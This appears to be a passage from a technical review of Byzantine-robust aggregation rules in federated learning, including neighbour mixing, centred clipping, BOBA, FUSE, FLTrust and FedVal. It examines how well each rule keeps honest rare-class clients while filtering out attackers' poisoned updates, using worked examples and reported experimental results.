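*Fixing by Mixing* objects to the randomness of bucketing. A lucky shuffle spreads the attackers' updates over few buckets and an unlucky one over many, so the guarantee holds only on average. Its alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance. The server replaces every update with the average of its $n - \hat f$ nearest neighbours, counting the update itself:

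$$y_i = \frac{1}{n - \hat f} \sum_{j=1}^{n - \hat f} u_{i:j} ,$$

where $u_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $u_i$. It then applies a robust rule to $y_1, \ldots, y_n$. Finding the neighbours requires comparing every pair of updates, which costs about as much as Krum.

Mixing makes honest updates more alike because their neighbourhoods overlap. With ten clients and $\hat f = 2$, each average covers eight updates, and any two averages share at least six. Mixing also dilutes attackers' influence, since at most two of the eight updates in any average can be theirs. A robust rule is still needed afterwards, because an attacker's enormous update remains part of its own average.

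If a rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, the paper proves that the same rule after mixing has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8 \hat f}{n - \hat f}\,(\kappa + 1) .$$

For the medians and Krum, the known values of $\kappa$ stay above a fixed number however small $\hat f$ is. After mixing, the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\hat f / n$, which is the best possible rate. With 100 clients and $\hat f = 1$, the bound for the geometric median falls from 4.1 to 0.41. With ten clients and $\hat f = 2$, however, it rises from 7.1 to 16.2. The formula lowers the bound only if

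$$\frac{\hat f}{n} < \frac{\kappa}{8 + 9\kappa} ,$$

which is never more than one ninth. Mixing may well help beyond that point, but this proof doesn't show it.

The paper's experiments suggest that it helps. They used MNIST with strong label skew ($\alpha = 0.1$) and 17 clients, four of them attackers (24 percent). The table shows each rule's accuracy (%) under whichever of five attacks lowered it most. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0 percent.

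| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Neighbour mixing clearly beat bucketing here, and bucketing even made the geometric median worse. All the figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best accuracy reached at any point in training. They also don't show accuracy for individual classes. MNIST's digits are about equally common, so a loss of 19 points could mean that the model stopped recognising two digits entirely or got worse at all ten.

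Chen and colleagues extended the theory to the case where the server overestimates the number of attackers. The variant of Krum that came within a factor of 84 of their lower bound applies Krum after neighbour mixing, so mixing can bring a rule close to that bound but not below it.

With the ten clients and $\hat f = 2$, a common-class client's eight nearest updates are all $(1,0)$, so its mixed update is also $(1,0)$. A rare-class client averages its own group's two updates with six common ones and gets $(0.75, 0.25)$. Eight of the ten mixed updates are therefore $(1,0)$, so the median returns $(1,0)$. This also follows from the earlier proof about agreeing majorities, because mixing followed by a median is an $(\hat f, \kappa)$-robust rule.

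Mixing does help if three clients have the rare class. Each of the seven common-class clients then has to include one rare-class update among its eight neighbours, so all seven mixed updates become $(0.875, 0.125)$. Krum and the median return this instead of $(1,0)$. The rare-class component, 0.125, is still less than half of the 0.3 that plain averaging would give.

### Centred clipping

Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in *Learning from History*, starts from a guess $v$ and computes

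$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v)\, \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v \rVert}\right) .$$

An update within distance $\tau$ of the guess $v$ counts in full. If an update is farther away, the method keeps its direction from $v$ but shortens the distance to $\tau$, so none of the $n$ clients can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ per step. Norm clipping does the same with $v = 0$. The guess is usually the previous round's result, and one step per round is normally enough. One step needs only a sum over clients, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation.

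In the ten-client example with $v = (1,0)$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the eight common-class updates equal the guess and exert no pull. The other two are $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ away, so the rule shortens the pull of each to 0.5, and the result is about $(0.93, 0.07)$. The rare-class component is 0.07, compared with 0.2 under plain averaging. More steps from the same guess raise it only to 0.09. Two attackers at $(0,1)$ would have the same pull, and they could pull equally hard in any other direction.

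This result seems to contradict the proof that a $(2, \kappa)$-robust rule must return $(1,0)$. The explanation is that a fixed radius doesn't meet the definition. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove that centred clipping does meet it with the radius

$$\tau^2 = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} \Big( \lVert v - \bar u \rVert^2 + V \Big) ,$$

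where $\bar u$ and $V$ are the average and variance of the honest updates. If the eight common-class clients are the honest ones and $v = (1,0)$, both terms are zero. The radius is then zero as well, and the rare class keeps nothing. Centred clipping leaves the rare class some influence only when the radius is larger than strict robustness allows.

The server can't compute this radius because it doesn't know which updates are honest. Karimireddy and colleagues called the automatic choice of $\tau$ an important open question and used $\tau = 10/(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight each client gives to its past gradients. The unbalanced MNIST test, in which centred clipping matched plain averaging, had $\beta = 0$, so the radius was 10. If few honest updates were more than 10 away from the guess, the rule clipped very little and was in effect plain averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues don't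 report how often it clipped, so the result is weak evidence that clipping itself protects rare classes.

The attacks in the early tests may also have been too easy. In *Learning from History*, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was stable for clipping radii from 0.1 to 1,000, which suggests that the defence did not depend on the limit. Wang, Sheng and colleagues point out that one attack in the bucketing paper sent vectors so small that ordinary averaging could handle them. They tested larger vectors on MNIST with 20 clients, five of them attackers, and half the data sorted by label. Under a gradient-reversing attack, centred clipping (in an equivalent form that minimises the Huber loss) fell to 9.8 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, while the coordinate-wise median reached 93.6 percent.

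They attribute the failure to the limited pull that distant updates keep. Attackers can pull in the same direction every round, so the error accumulates. Their replacement, based on a truncated-quadratic loss, ignores any update farther than $\tau$ from the current estimate. Its accuracy was at least 95.0 percent under all six attacks, compared with 88.1 percent for the next best rule. However, it again rejects rare-class updates outright. They estimate $\tau$ from medians, and for the ten clients starting at $(1,0)$ that estimate is zero, so the rule ignores both rare-class updates.

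### Comparisons since 2025

Wang, Sheng and colleagues also tested adding bucketing and neighbour mixing to older rules. Bucketing made the rules fail when more than four of the 20 clients were attackers, while the same rules without bucketing could withstand at least six. This agrees with the theory, because five attackers can contaminate half of the ten buckets.

Neighbour mixing did better, and with half the data sorted by label, the aggregation rules kept high accuracy even with nine attackers. With six attackers, mixing helped several rules when up to 60 percent of the data was sorted, but they failed above 80 percent. As honest clients differ more from one another, attackers' updates are more likely to be among a client's nearest neighbours. Mixing therefore failed at the levels of skew where a class is most likely to belong to only a few clients.

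These results are all overall accuracies. The FUSE comparison by Sun and colleagues did count rejections of high-loss clients, but its seven baselines did not include bucketing, neighbour mixing or centred clipping. Estimates of how well these three methods preserve a rare class's recall under attack therefore still come largely from calculation.

### How rare a class these methods can keep

The calculation is simple for two groups without noise. After bucketing, the coordinate-wise median moves towards the rare class only if about half the buckets contain a client that has it. If a share $p$ of many clients have the class, this requires

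$$1 - (1-p)^s \ge \tfrac12 .$$

Larger buckets lower the required share, but they also lower the number of attackers the median can withstand.

| Bucket size | Attackers must be below | Share of clients who must have the class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 29% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 16% |
| 10 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 69 | 0.7% | 1% |

The class must always have somewhat more holders than the largest number of attackers the server guards against. With the recommended buckets of two, a class held by a fifth of the clients is still too rare.

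Neighbour mixing has a similar threshold. If $h$ of the $n$ clients have the class, with $\hat f < h < n/2$, mixing followed by the median gives the rare class a weight of

$$\frac{h - \hat f}{n - \hat f}$$

instead of $h/n$. In effect, the method subtracts $\hat f$ clients from the group. With 100 clients and $\hat f = 10$, a group of 30 gets 22 percent of the weight, a group of 20 gets 11 percent, and a group of 11 gets 1 percent. A group of ten gets nothing. Noise blurs these thresholds, as it did for the geometric median in the ten-client example.

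Centred clipping has no such threshold. The rare class keeps a fraction $\tau / \lVert u - v \rVert$ of its normal influence, about 35 percent in the example, whether 200 clients in a thousand hold it or only one does. Of the three methods, only centred clipping can help a class with $\hat f$ holders or fewer, and in doing so it gives the same number of attackers equal influence.

Bucketing and mixing can therefore restore moderately rare classes, those with clearly more than $\hat f$ holders. But all three methods approximate the plain average, and even recovering it perfectly may not be enough if a class has few examples overall. *FedLTLib* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning with unbalanced classes, tested plain averaging with an imbalance factor of 100, which usually means that the largest class has 100 times as many examples as the smallest. Accuracy on the rarest classes fell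 sharply, and on a dataset with 200 classes it was often close to zero, although accuracy on the common classes remained moderately good.

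## The view that the server should judge class content instead of distance

Mixing and clipping reduce the penalty for lying far from the other clients but don't remove it. Bao and He argue that distance is the wrong test under label skew. Expected honest gradients form a simplex with one corner per class. If a client has only a rare class, its expected gradient is far from the centre but at a corner, where an honest gradient may well be. Apart from noise, no honest gradient lies outside the simplex. A server that knew the corners could accept every update that some mix of classes could have produced and reject the others.

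BOBA uses the clients' own updates to find the flat surface that contains the simplex, then uses a few labelled examples on the server to locate the simplex's corners.

### How BOBA recovers a client's mix of classes

With $c$ classes, the simplex lies in a flat surface of $c-1$ dimensions. The standard tool for fitting such a surface is the truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which minimises the total squared distance from the points to the surface. Because the distances are squared, a single attacker can largely determine the fit. In Bao and He's example, $n$ honest gradients lie along the x-axis between −1 and 1, and one attacker's gradient at $(100n, 100n)$ tilts the fitted line to roughly $y = x$.

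BOBA therefore fits the surface $\mathcal P$ only to the $n - \hat f$ gradients closest to it:

$$\min_{\mathcal P,\, S} \; \sum_{i \in S} \lVert g_i - \Pi_{\mathcal P}(g_i) \rVert^2, \qquad |S| = n - \hat f ,$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal P}(g_i)$ is the point of the surface nearest to $g_i$. Trying every possible set $S$ would take far too long, so the server

1. starts from the surface through its own estimates of the class gradients,
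2. selects the $n - \hat f$ client gradients closest to the surface,
3. refits the surface to the selected gradients, and
4. repeats the last two steps until the selection settles.

Finding the surface took three to five fits per round on average in Bao and He's experiments. The server then replaces every client's gradient with the nearest point on the surface. This removes any part of an attacker's gradient that points off the surface, and mostly noise from an honest client's. At this stage, BOBA has not yet rejected any client.

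An attacker can still send an extreme point on the surface itself. To catch this, the server computes an average gradient $\hat\gamma_z$ from 20 or 30 trusted examples of each class $z$, and solves

$$\sum_{z=1}^{c} \hat\pi_{iz}\, \Pi_{\mathcal P}(\hat\gamma_z) = \Pi_{\mathcal P}(g_i), \qquad \sum_{z=1}^{c} \hat\pi_{iz} = 1 .$$

The solution $\hat\pi_{iz}$ estimates the share of class $z$ in client $i$'s data. A real share can't be negative, so if the estimate is strongly negative, an honest dataset probably didn't produce the update. BOBA rejects clients with any estimated share below −0.5 and averages the projected gradients of the rest. If more than $\hat f$ clients fall below that threshold, it rejects only the worst $\hat f$. In a round without attackers, BOBA can keep every client, whereas Multi-Krum always rejects a fixed number.

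The threshold is below zero because the estimates are noisy. If a client has no examples of a class, its true share is zero, and the estimate will often be slightly negative. With ten classes and two per client, nearly every honest client would fall below a threshold of zero, and BOBA would reject $\hat f$ clients per round even without attackers.

This tolerance also helps attackers. With ten classes, an update can pass with a share of 5.5 for one class and −0.5 for each of the other nine, although no honest client has a share above 1. Bao and He's bound on how far accepted attackers can shift the average class mix is therefore six times the shift attackers could achieve by imitating honest clients. Two attackers can also cancel the contribution of a client that has only a rare class by each sending an update with a share of −0.5 for that class.

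### A rare mixture and a negative one

Suppose clients with only the common class send $(1, 0)$ and clients with only the rare class send $(0, 1)$. Of ten clients, seven are honest and have only the common class, two are honest and have only the rare class, and one is an attacker that sends $(1.8, -0.8)$. The server sets $\hat f = 1$. The average of the nine honest updates is about $(0.78, 0.22)$.

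Multi-Krum gives the attacker a lower outlier score than the rare-class clients. The attacker's squared distance from the common group is 1.28, compared with 2 for a rare-class client. With seven neighbours each, the Krum scores are 1.28 for a common-class client, 8.96 for the attacker and 12 for a rare-class client. If Multi-Krum keeps nine updates, it discards one rare-class update, keeps the attacker's and returns about $(0.98, 0.02)$.

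BOBA checks each update's class shares instead of its distance from the others. The update $(0, 1)$ is 0 percent common class and 100 percent rare class, so it passes. The attacker's update would have to be 180 percent common class and −80 percent rare class, so BOBA rejects it and returns the exact average of the honest updates.

If the attacker sends $(2, 2)$, which is off the line through the two class updates, BOBA moves that update to the nearest point on the line, $(0.5, 0.5)$. The attacker then counts as a client with an even mix of the two classes, and the result is $(0.75, 0.25)$, close to the honest average.

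This example satisfies Bao and He's condition, because any eight of the nine honest clients include at least one with the rare class. With $\hat f = 2$, the example would fail the condition. The seven common-class updates and the attacker's $(2, 2)$ lie exactly on one line, just as eight honest updates lie exactly on the true line, so BOBA would find the true line only because its search starts from the trusted examples.

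### BOBA's results

Bao and He trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AGNews, with at most a few classes per client. Attackers made up 15 of the 115 clients on the two image datasets and 54 of the 214 on AGNews. In each case, the server's estimate of the number of attackers, $\hat f$, was slightly too high. The attackers sent random noise, the average honest update reversed and enlarged, or small shifts within the normal spread of honest updates.

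The table gives the largest drop in recall for any single class, compared with plain averaging, when there are no attackers, and the lowest accuracy under the three attacks. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Rule | Largest recall drop, no attack (MNIST / CIFAR-10 / AGNews), points | Lowest accuracy under attack (same order), % |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 93.9 / 80.8 / 89.9 | 42.4 / 34.7 / 65.7 |
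| Coordinate-wise median | 75.4 / 81.4 / 10.3 | 42.4 / 7.7 / 55.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.3 / 79.2 / 5.4 | 57.1 / 13.1 / 62.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.1 / 9.4 / 5.3 | 89.2 / 54.8 / 77.0 |
| Multi-Krum after bucketing | 5.2 / 4.2 / 3.5 | 88.8 / 24.3 / 9.3 |
| Geometric median | 6.1 / 4.1 / 0.5 | 78.0 / 42.0 / 76.2 |
| BOBA | 4.5 / 2.6 / 0.4 | 90.5 / 68.2 / 87.9 |

Without attackers, BOBA was slightly better than the geometric median. On MNIST, BOBA's recall drop varied between runs by more than the difference between the two methods. Under attack, BOBA's advantage was much larger, and it stayed within 2 points of what plain averaging achieved without attackers (90.7, 70.2 and 88.3 percent).

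Bao and He did not report recall under attack. But these test sets have roughly equal numbers of each class, so forgetting one digit entirely would have lowered accuracy on MNIST by about 9 points. BOBA's accuracy of 90.5 percent makes it very unlikely that this happened. The equal class sizes also limit what the experiment can show about rare classes. On the image datasets, about a fifth of the clients had each class, and no class had few examples overall.

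The trusted examples alone could not have produced these results, because a model trained only on them reached just 82.4 percent on MNIST and 23.4 percent on CIFAR-10. Bao and He also tried mixing the server's own gradient into other robust rules, and none of the mixtures they tested on MNIST beat the best unmixed rules both with and without attackers.

A smaller test on spam detection, with 12 honest clients and three attackers, measured BOBA's accuracy with each part removed in turn. When BOBA used the surface from the trusted examples without refitting it, accuracy fell from 93.4 to 84.6 percent even without attackers. When BOBA refitted the surface but skipped the check for negative shares, accuracy was unchanged without attackers but fell to 39.4 percent under the reversal attack.

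### From a simplex to a cone

BOBA requires the shares to sum to one. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues pointed out that this fails in q-fair training, where clients multiply their updates by a power of their own loss. If $h_z$ is the update for class $z$ alone, an honest client with loss $F_i$ sends

$$u_i = F_i^{\,q} \sum_{z=1}^{c} \pi_{iz}\, h_z = \sum_{z=1}^{c} a_{iz}\, h_z, \qquad a_{iz} = F_i^{\,q}\, \pi_{iz} \ge 0 .$$

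The coefficients $a_{iz}$ are still non-negative, but their sum is now $F_i^{\,q}$. Honest updates therefore spread out from the simplex along rays from the origin and fill part of the cone of all combinations of the $h_z$ with non-negative coefficients.

On a partly trained MNIST model, Sun and colleagues measured the squared error of the best fit to each honest update, as a fraction of the update's squared length. For ordinary updates, the median was 0.178 with a cone and 0.185 with a simplex. When the updates were multiplied by the loss, the median stayed at 0.178 with a cone but rose to 1.077 with a simplex, which is worse than fitting every update with the zero vector.

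Their method, FUSE, computes the class updates from 20 trusted examples per class and puts them in the columns of a matrix $G$. For the inspected part $v_i$ of each client's update, it solves a non-negative least squares problem, which finds the closest point in the cone:

$$\hat a_i = \arg\min_{a \ge 0} \lVert v_i - G a \rVert^2 .$$

The solution yields two scores,

$$L_i = \sum_{z} \hat a_{iz}, \qquad D_i = \frac{\lVert v_i - G \hat a_i \rVert^2}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2} .$$

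The sum $L_i$ measures scale, and the residual $D_i$ measures how badly the update fits any mix of classes. FUSE first rejects up to $\hat f$ updates whose sum exceeds 2.5 times the median. If that leaves part of the quota unfilled, it fills the rest by rejecting the updates with the largest residuals.

The server can also estimate each client's loss from the coefficients. It divides $\hat a_i$ by $L_i$ to get class shares, then weights the model's loss on the trusted examples by these shares. FUSE uses the estimate to shrink the combined step without changing its direction. In training on MNIST, the estimated and true losses had a correlation of 0.92.

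Suppose, with $q = 1$, that the common class has a loss of 0.5 and the rare class a loss of 1. Common-class clients send $(0.5, 0)$ and rare-class clients send $(0, 1)$. The rare-class sum is twice the median and its residual is zero, so the update passes both tests. An attacker who sends $(0.9, -0.4)$ has a plausible sum, but the closest point in the cone is $(0.9, 0)$, which leaves 16 percent of the squared length unexplained. This is the largest residual, so FUSE rejects the update. An attacker who multiplies the rare-class update by five sends $(0, 5)$, which lies in the cone but has a sum ten times the median.

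### Whom FUSE and BOBA reject

Sun and colleagues compared FUSE with other methods in the same set-up as their H-nobs audit, with ten honest clients and four attackers per round. They gave the correct number to every method that needs a quota. Two of the seven attacks reversed the honest average, and one of these also tripled it. A third sent random noise, and a fourth copied the update of the client with the highest loss and made it five times as long. The other three were designed to stay within the normal spread of honest updates.

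Under the worst attack, FUSE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.9 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for the best other method. The corresponding figures were 92.4 and 88.5 percent on MNIST, 78.3 and 61.2 percent on EMNIST, and 77.8 and 64.4 percent on AGNews. FUSE's AGNews figure is slightly too high because it leaves out one of the five runs, which collapsed when attackers reversed the average. With no attackers and the quota set to zero, FUSE was at most 2.6 points behind the best method.

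The audit also covered BOBA and FUSE. The table shows the percentage of updates each method rejected in the first 300 rounds, pooled over all seven attacks.

| Dataset | High-loss honest updates, BOBA | High-loss honest updates, FUSE | Attackers' updates, BOBA | Attackers' updates, FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 27.1 | 98.7 |
| MNIST | 5.6 | 1.7 | 36.8 | 96.1 |
| EMNIST | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 99.8 |
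| AGNews | 0.0 | 9.7 | 29.7 | 85.7 |

BOBA rarely rejected high-loss clients, but it rarely rejected attackers either. These results differ greatly from those in Bao and He's own tests, partly because of the comparison's design. The clients multiplied their updates by their losses, which breaks BOBA's assumption about the sum. There were also too few clients. With 14 updates and $\hat f = 4$, Bao and He's condition would require any six honest updates to determine a simplex with ten corners, which is impossible. Any ten updates also lie exactly on some nine-dimensional surface, so the server learns nothing from a perfect fit. BOBA's guarantee therefore does not apply to the three image datasets. On AGNews, which has four classes, the condition could have held, yet BOBA still removed only 30 percent of the attackers.

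Sun and colleagues replaced the cone with a simplex inside FUSE and reran it on MNIST to isolate the effect of the geometry. The simplex detected 56 and 62 percent of attackers in two of the attacks that imitate the normal spread of honest updates, while the cone detected all of them. But when attackers reversed the honest average, the simplex detected 92 percent and the cone only 58 percent.

A cone is probably weak against reversal because class gradients can point in opposite directions. In a two-class softmax, for example, the two classes update the final biases in exactly opposite directions. Reversing one class's bias update therefore gives a positive multiple of the other's, which is inside the cone. The updates to the other parameters usually aren't exactly opposite, but the difference isn't always large enough to expose the attacker.

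### The failure on AGNews

The AGNews figures in the table are averages over seven attacks. FUSE removed every attacker under six of them (85.7 percent) and none under ALIE, which shifts the honest average by a small amount. FUSE always rejects exactly $\hat f$ updates, so under ALIE all four updates it rejected in each round came from honest clients.

Those rejections fell disproportionately on the clients that q-fair training is meant to help. Under ALIE, FUSE rejected 68 percent of the updates from the highest-loss fifth, which is two of the ten honest clients in each round. That leaves about 2.6 rejections per round among the other eight, or 33 percent. The highest-loss fifth's average rejection rate across all attacks is 9.7 percent because FUSE rejected none of their updates under the other attacks. Sun and colleagues explain that FUSE removes high-loss clients with the least typical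 class mixes when attackers' updates lie close to the cone.

It was hard to tell from overall accuracy that the filter had rejected two thirds of the high-loss updates early in training. ALIE lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, from 82.3 to 78.6 percent, although this was the largest drop under any attack in the runs that finished.

The audit also stops early. Over all of training, the highest-loss fifth on CIFAR-10 kept 95.2 percent of its combined weight, compared with 99.8 percent in the first 300 rounds. On MNIST the figures were 94.3 and 98.5 percent. On AGNews the share kept was slightly higher over all of training than in the first 300 rounds.

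### The scale test and unlearned classes

FUSE's scale test could reject honest rare-class clients even when their updates fit the cone perfectly. With $q = 1$, the recovered sum equals the client's loss, so the test rejects clients whose loss is more than 2.5 times the median. In the earlier example, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on common classes and 0.02 on a rare one, so the losses are about 0.05 and 3.9. If the median client has no rare-class examples, the test rejects any client with more than about 2 percent rare-class examples.

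Sun and colleagues' experiments did not test such a case. Label skew was only moderate and classes were similar in size, so honest clients had similar losses. At round 600 on MNIST, the middle 80 percent of honest clients had losses between 0.20 and 0.30. FUSE is guaranteed never to reject an honest client for its scale only if every honest sum is within a factor of about 1.6 of the honest median. A model that has learned everything except one rare class would probably violate this condition by a wide margin.

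Lowering $q$ reduces the problem. With $q = 0$, which is ordinary training, all honest sums are ideally 1, so the scale test should not single out rare-class clients. The conflict therefore comes from combining loss weighting with a limit on scale, not from class recovery itself.

### Whether examples of a class look alike

Both methods assume that a class looks the same on every client. Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving clients different lighting, rotations and image corruptions but leaving the trusted examples unaltered. Over 300 rounds, FUSE rejected only 1.4 to 2.0 percent of honest updates. The worst attack lowered accuracy by at most 1 point compared with training on the same altered data without an attack.

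That is encouraging for hospitals with different scanners, but less so for clients with rare examples within a class. Wang and colleagues' photographs of Southwest planes, for instance, belong to a common class that the model mostly recognises already. If it misclassifies these planes, their gradient may differ greatly from the average gradient for aeroplanes. The update would then fit every known class poorly, even though the client's labels are correct. Neither Bao and He nor Sun and colleagues tested such clients.

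Clients with very few examples may have a similar problem, since an average over five images can be far from the class average. BOBA penalises these clients less because its projection removes noise that points off the surface, whereas FUSE counts that noise in the residual. Under FUSE, a small client with an ordinary class mix may therefore rank among the most suspicious.

The class structure is also much clearer in some layers than in others. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the trusted class updates explained 85 to 92 percent of the squared length of honest updates in the final layer. Over the whole network, they explained 25 percent at round 299 and 5 percent at the end of training. Part of this gap arises because 20 examples per class are too few to estimate millions of parameters well. FUSE therefore inspects only the final layer of the image models, which leaves attackers free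 to change the other layers.

Local training weakens the structure further, because the simplex and cone are exact only for a single gradient step. When clients on MNIST took five steps per round instead of one, the median honest residual rose from 0.14 to 0.36, and the share of attackers that FUSE caught fell from 88 to 79 percent. Bao and He found that updates still lay near a low-dimensional surface after several steps, and BOBA remained the best method in their MNIST test. Phones may take many more steps per round than the clients in these tests.

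### What the server must already know

A server needs few trusted examples. Bao and He found that about five per class were enough for BOBA on CIFAR-10, but one was too few. Using one example per class instead of 20 lowered FUSE's accuracy on MNIST under the worst attack by only 2 points. In a test on CIFAR-10, increasing the number from five to 50 per class reduced false rejections from 3.2 to 0.9 percent.

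The server needs correctly labelled examples of every class, including the rarest. For a rare disease, even five cases may be difficult to obtain, since the hospitals joined a federated system to avoid sharing their patients' data. The classes must also have distinguishable gradients. If a rare disease has nearly the same gradient as a common one, a small amount of noise can shift much of the estimated share from one to the other.

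Recovering class shares also weakens privacy, because it reveals to the server roughly which diseases each hospital treats and in what proportions. It requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

The list of classes must also be complete. In the earlier example of ten honest clients, eight are at $(1, 0)$ and two are at $(0, 1)$. If the server has $\hat f = 2$ but no examples of the rare class, the known class accounts for no part of the two rare-class updates. Each then has a residual of 1, the highest possible, so FUSE rejects both. With one known class, BOBA's simplex is a single point, so BOBA moves every update to $(1, 0)$. This keeps both rare-class clients but removes all the rare-class information from their updates.

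## The view that the server should test model behaviour or look for groups of similar clients

BOBA and FUSE judge an update by the mix of classes that could have produced it. In other methods, the server compares a distant update with one it computes on its own data, tests the client's model on sample images, or checks whether other clients send similar updates. Any of these checks could clear an honest client with unusual data. But each requires either that the server has examples of the rare class or that other clients hold it, which may not be the case.

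### FLTrust and the server's own update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that earlier defences fail because the server has no update it can trust. Their server therefore collects a small clean dataset, by default 100 examples, and in each round computes an update $u_0$ on it, just as a client would. Each client's update then gets a trust score

$$T_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{u_i \cdot u_0}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_0 \rVert}\right).$$

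The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i} \sum_i T_i\, \frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\, u_i .$$

The method has no $\hat f$ to set, and a client's distance from the other clients doesn't matter.

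Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20 percent of clients attacking. They created label skew by giving half of each class to one group of clients and spreading the rest over the other groups. On MNIST with 100 clients, a typical client would have had about 300 images of one digit and 33 of each other digit, so most clients would have had examples of every digit. The attacks were label flipping, updates optimised against Krum or the trimmed mean, a scaled-up backdoor, and an attack optimised against FLTrust.

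Without an attack, FLTrust misclassified 18 percent of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 16 percent for plain averaging, 25 percent for the coordinate-wise median and 54 percent for Krum. Under attack, FLTrust misclassified at most 20 percent.

These are overall error rates, so they don't show what happened to individual classes or how many honest updates got a weight of zero. One comparison suggests that some did. When Cao and colleagues kept negative scores instead of replacing them with zero, the error on skewed MNIST rose from 5 to 28 percent, with no attackers present. The replacement only matters if some scores are negative, so some honest updates must have pointed away from the server's. The full method ignores such updates.

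### FedVal and accuracy on each class

A server with labelled data can also test each client's model directly. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, run every returned model on a small validation set and measure its loss on each class separately. A client's score is

$$S_i = \sum_{z} \left[ \max\left(1, \Big(\frac{\bar L_z}{\bar L}\Big)^{s_2}\right) s_1\, \frac{\bar L_z - L_{z,i}}{\mathrm{MAD}_z} + C s_1 \right] .$$

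$L_{z,i}$ is the loss of client $i$'s model on class $z$, $\bar L_z$ is the average over clients, and $\bar L$ is the average over all classes. The fraction on the right measures how much better than average the client did on the class. Dividing by $\mathrm{MAD}_z$, the mean absolute deviation, puts all classes on a common scale. The first factor gives more weight to classes on which the models do badly. The constant $C s_1$ gives an average client a positive score. Valadi and colleagues set $s_1 = C = 3$, and the server adjusts $s_2$ in every round, starting from 3. The server then uses the scores as weights in the average.

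In the earlier example, eight clients with a common class send $(1,0)$ and two with a rare class send $(0,1)$. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 on the common class and 1.5 on the rare one, so that $\bar L = 1$ and the first factor for the rare class is $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$. If the deviations are taken over clients, a rare-class client is always 2.5 deviations better than average on its own class and 2.5 worse on the other. For a common-class client, both figures are 0.625. Without a further term for overall loss, each rare-class client scores about 35.8 and each common-class client about 13.5. The rare class gets 40 percent of the weight, twice what plain averaging would give it.

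Valadi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, ten per round. They removed two of the ten classes from 70 percent of the clients. Most of the methods they compared had near-zero accuracy on those two classes, but FedVal learned both. A method that rejects the clients with the highest validation loss also learned them to some extent, probably because it removed some of the clients that lacked the classes.

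Valadi and colleagues also used FEMNIST, with 3,597 writers as clients. Each digit has about four times as many examples as each letter, and lowercase letters are the least common. Accuracy on lowercase letters was 32 percent with plain averaging and 53 percent with FedVal, while accuracy on the more common characters stayed about the same. This is some of the most direct evidence that a robust rule can help classes with few examples. In a test on census data, they added recall for each demographic group to the score, and recall for under-represented groups rose from 19 to 50 percent.

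Valadi and colleagues mention no attackers in describing these fairness tests. In separate tests, between 10 and 80 percent of clients sent harmful updates or relabelled horses as deer, and FedVal kept the model accurate overall. These results therefore don't show how well the model would have recognised lowercase letters under attack. Valadi and colleagues also give no false-positive rate, since FedVal changes clients' weights instead of rejecting a fixed number of clients.

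### When the trusted data lack the rare class

Both methods depend on which classes the server's data contain. If FLTrust's trusted data have no examples of the rare class, the server's update in the ten-client example is $(1,0)$. The rare-class updates are perpendicular to it, so FLTrust gives them trust scores of zero and returns $(1,0)$, as Krum does.

FedVal does slightly better. When the server can test only the common class, a rare-class client scores $9 - 7.5 = 1.5$ and a common-class client about 10.9, so the rare-class clients get 3.3 percent of the weight instead of 20. The penalty grows as the class gets rarer, because the clients that hold it then lie more deviations from the average. If fewer than one client in six holds the class, those clients have negative scores and would get no weight.

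A representative sample may not be enough for FLTrust either. If the server's data have the same class mix as the clients' data, its update is $(0.8, 0.2)$. The trust scores, which are cosines with this update, are then 0.97 for common-class clients and 0.24 for rare-class ones. The eight common-class clients outnumber the others four to one and each has four times the trust score, so the rare class gets only 5.9 percent of the weight. If the server instead holds equal numbers of both classes, all the scores are 0.71 and the rare class gets its full 20 percent.

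Representative server data help more later in training. Once the common-class updates have shrunk to $(0.05, 0)$ while the rare-class updates are still $(0, 0.98)$, the server's own update is about $(0.04, 0.196)$ and points mostly towards the rare class. FLTrust then returns about $(0.09, 0.11)$, whereas Krum and both medians return $(0.05, 0)$.

But a small random sample can miss a rare class. If a class makes up 1 percent of the data, a random sample of 100 examples has a 37 percent chance of containing none of it. Even if the sample contains one such example, it would influence only about a third of the rounds, because the server in most of Cao and colleagues' experiments computed its update on a batch of 32 examples.

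The damage also depends on what other data the rare-class clients hold. Suppose the two clients have equal amounts of both classes and send $(0.5, 0.5)$, while the server's data still lack the rare class. Their trust scores are 0.71, and FLTrust returns about $(0.96, 0.11)$. The rare-class part is slightly larger than the 0.1 that plain averaging would give. A general hospital with some cases of a rare disease can therefore contribute information about it even when the server has no data on that disease, while a specialist clinic can't.

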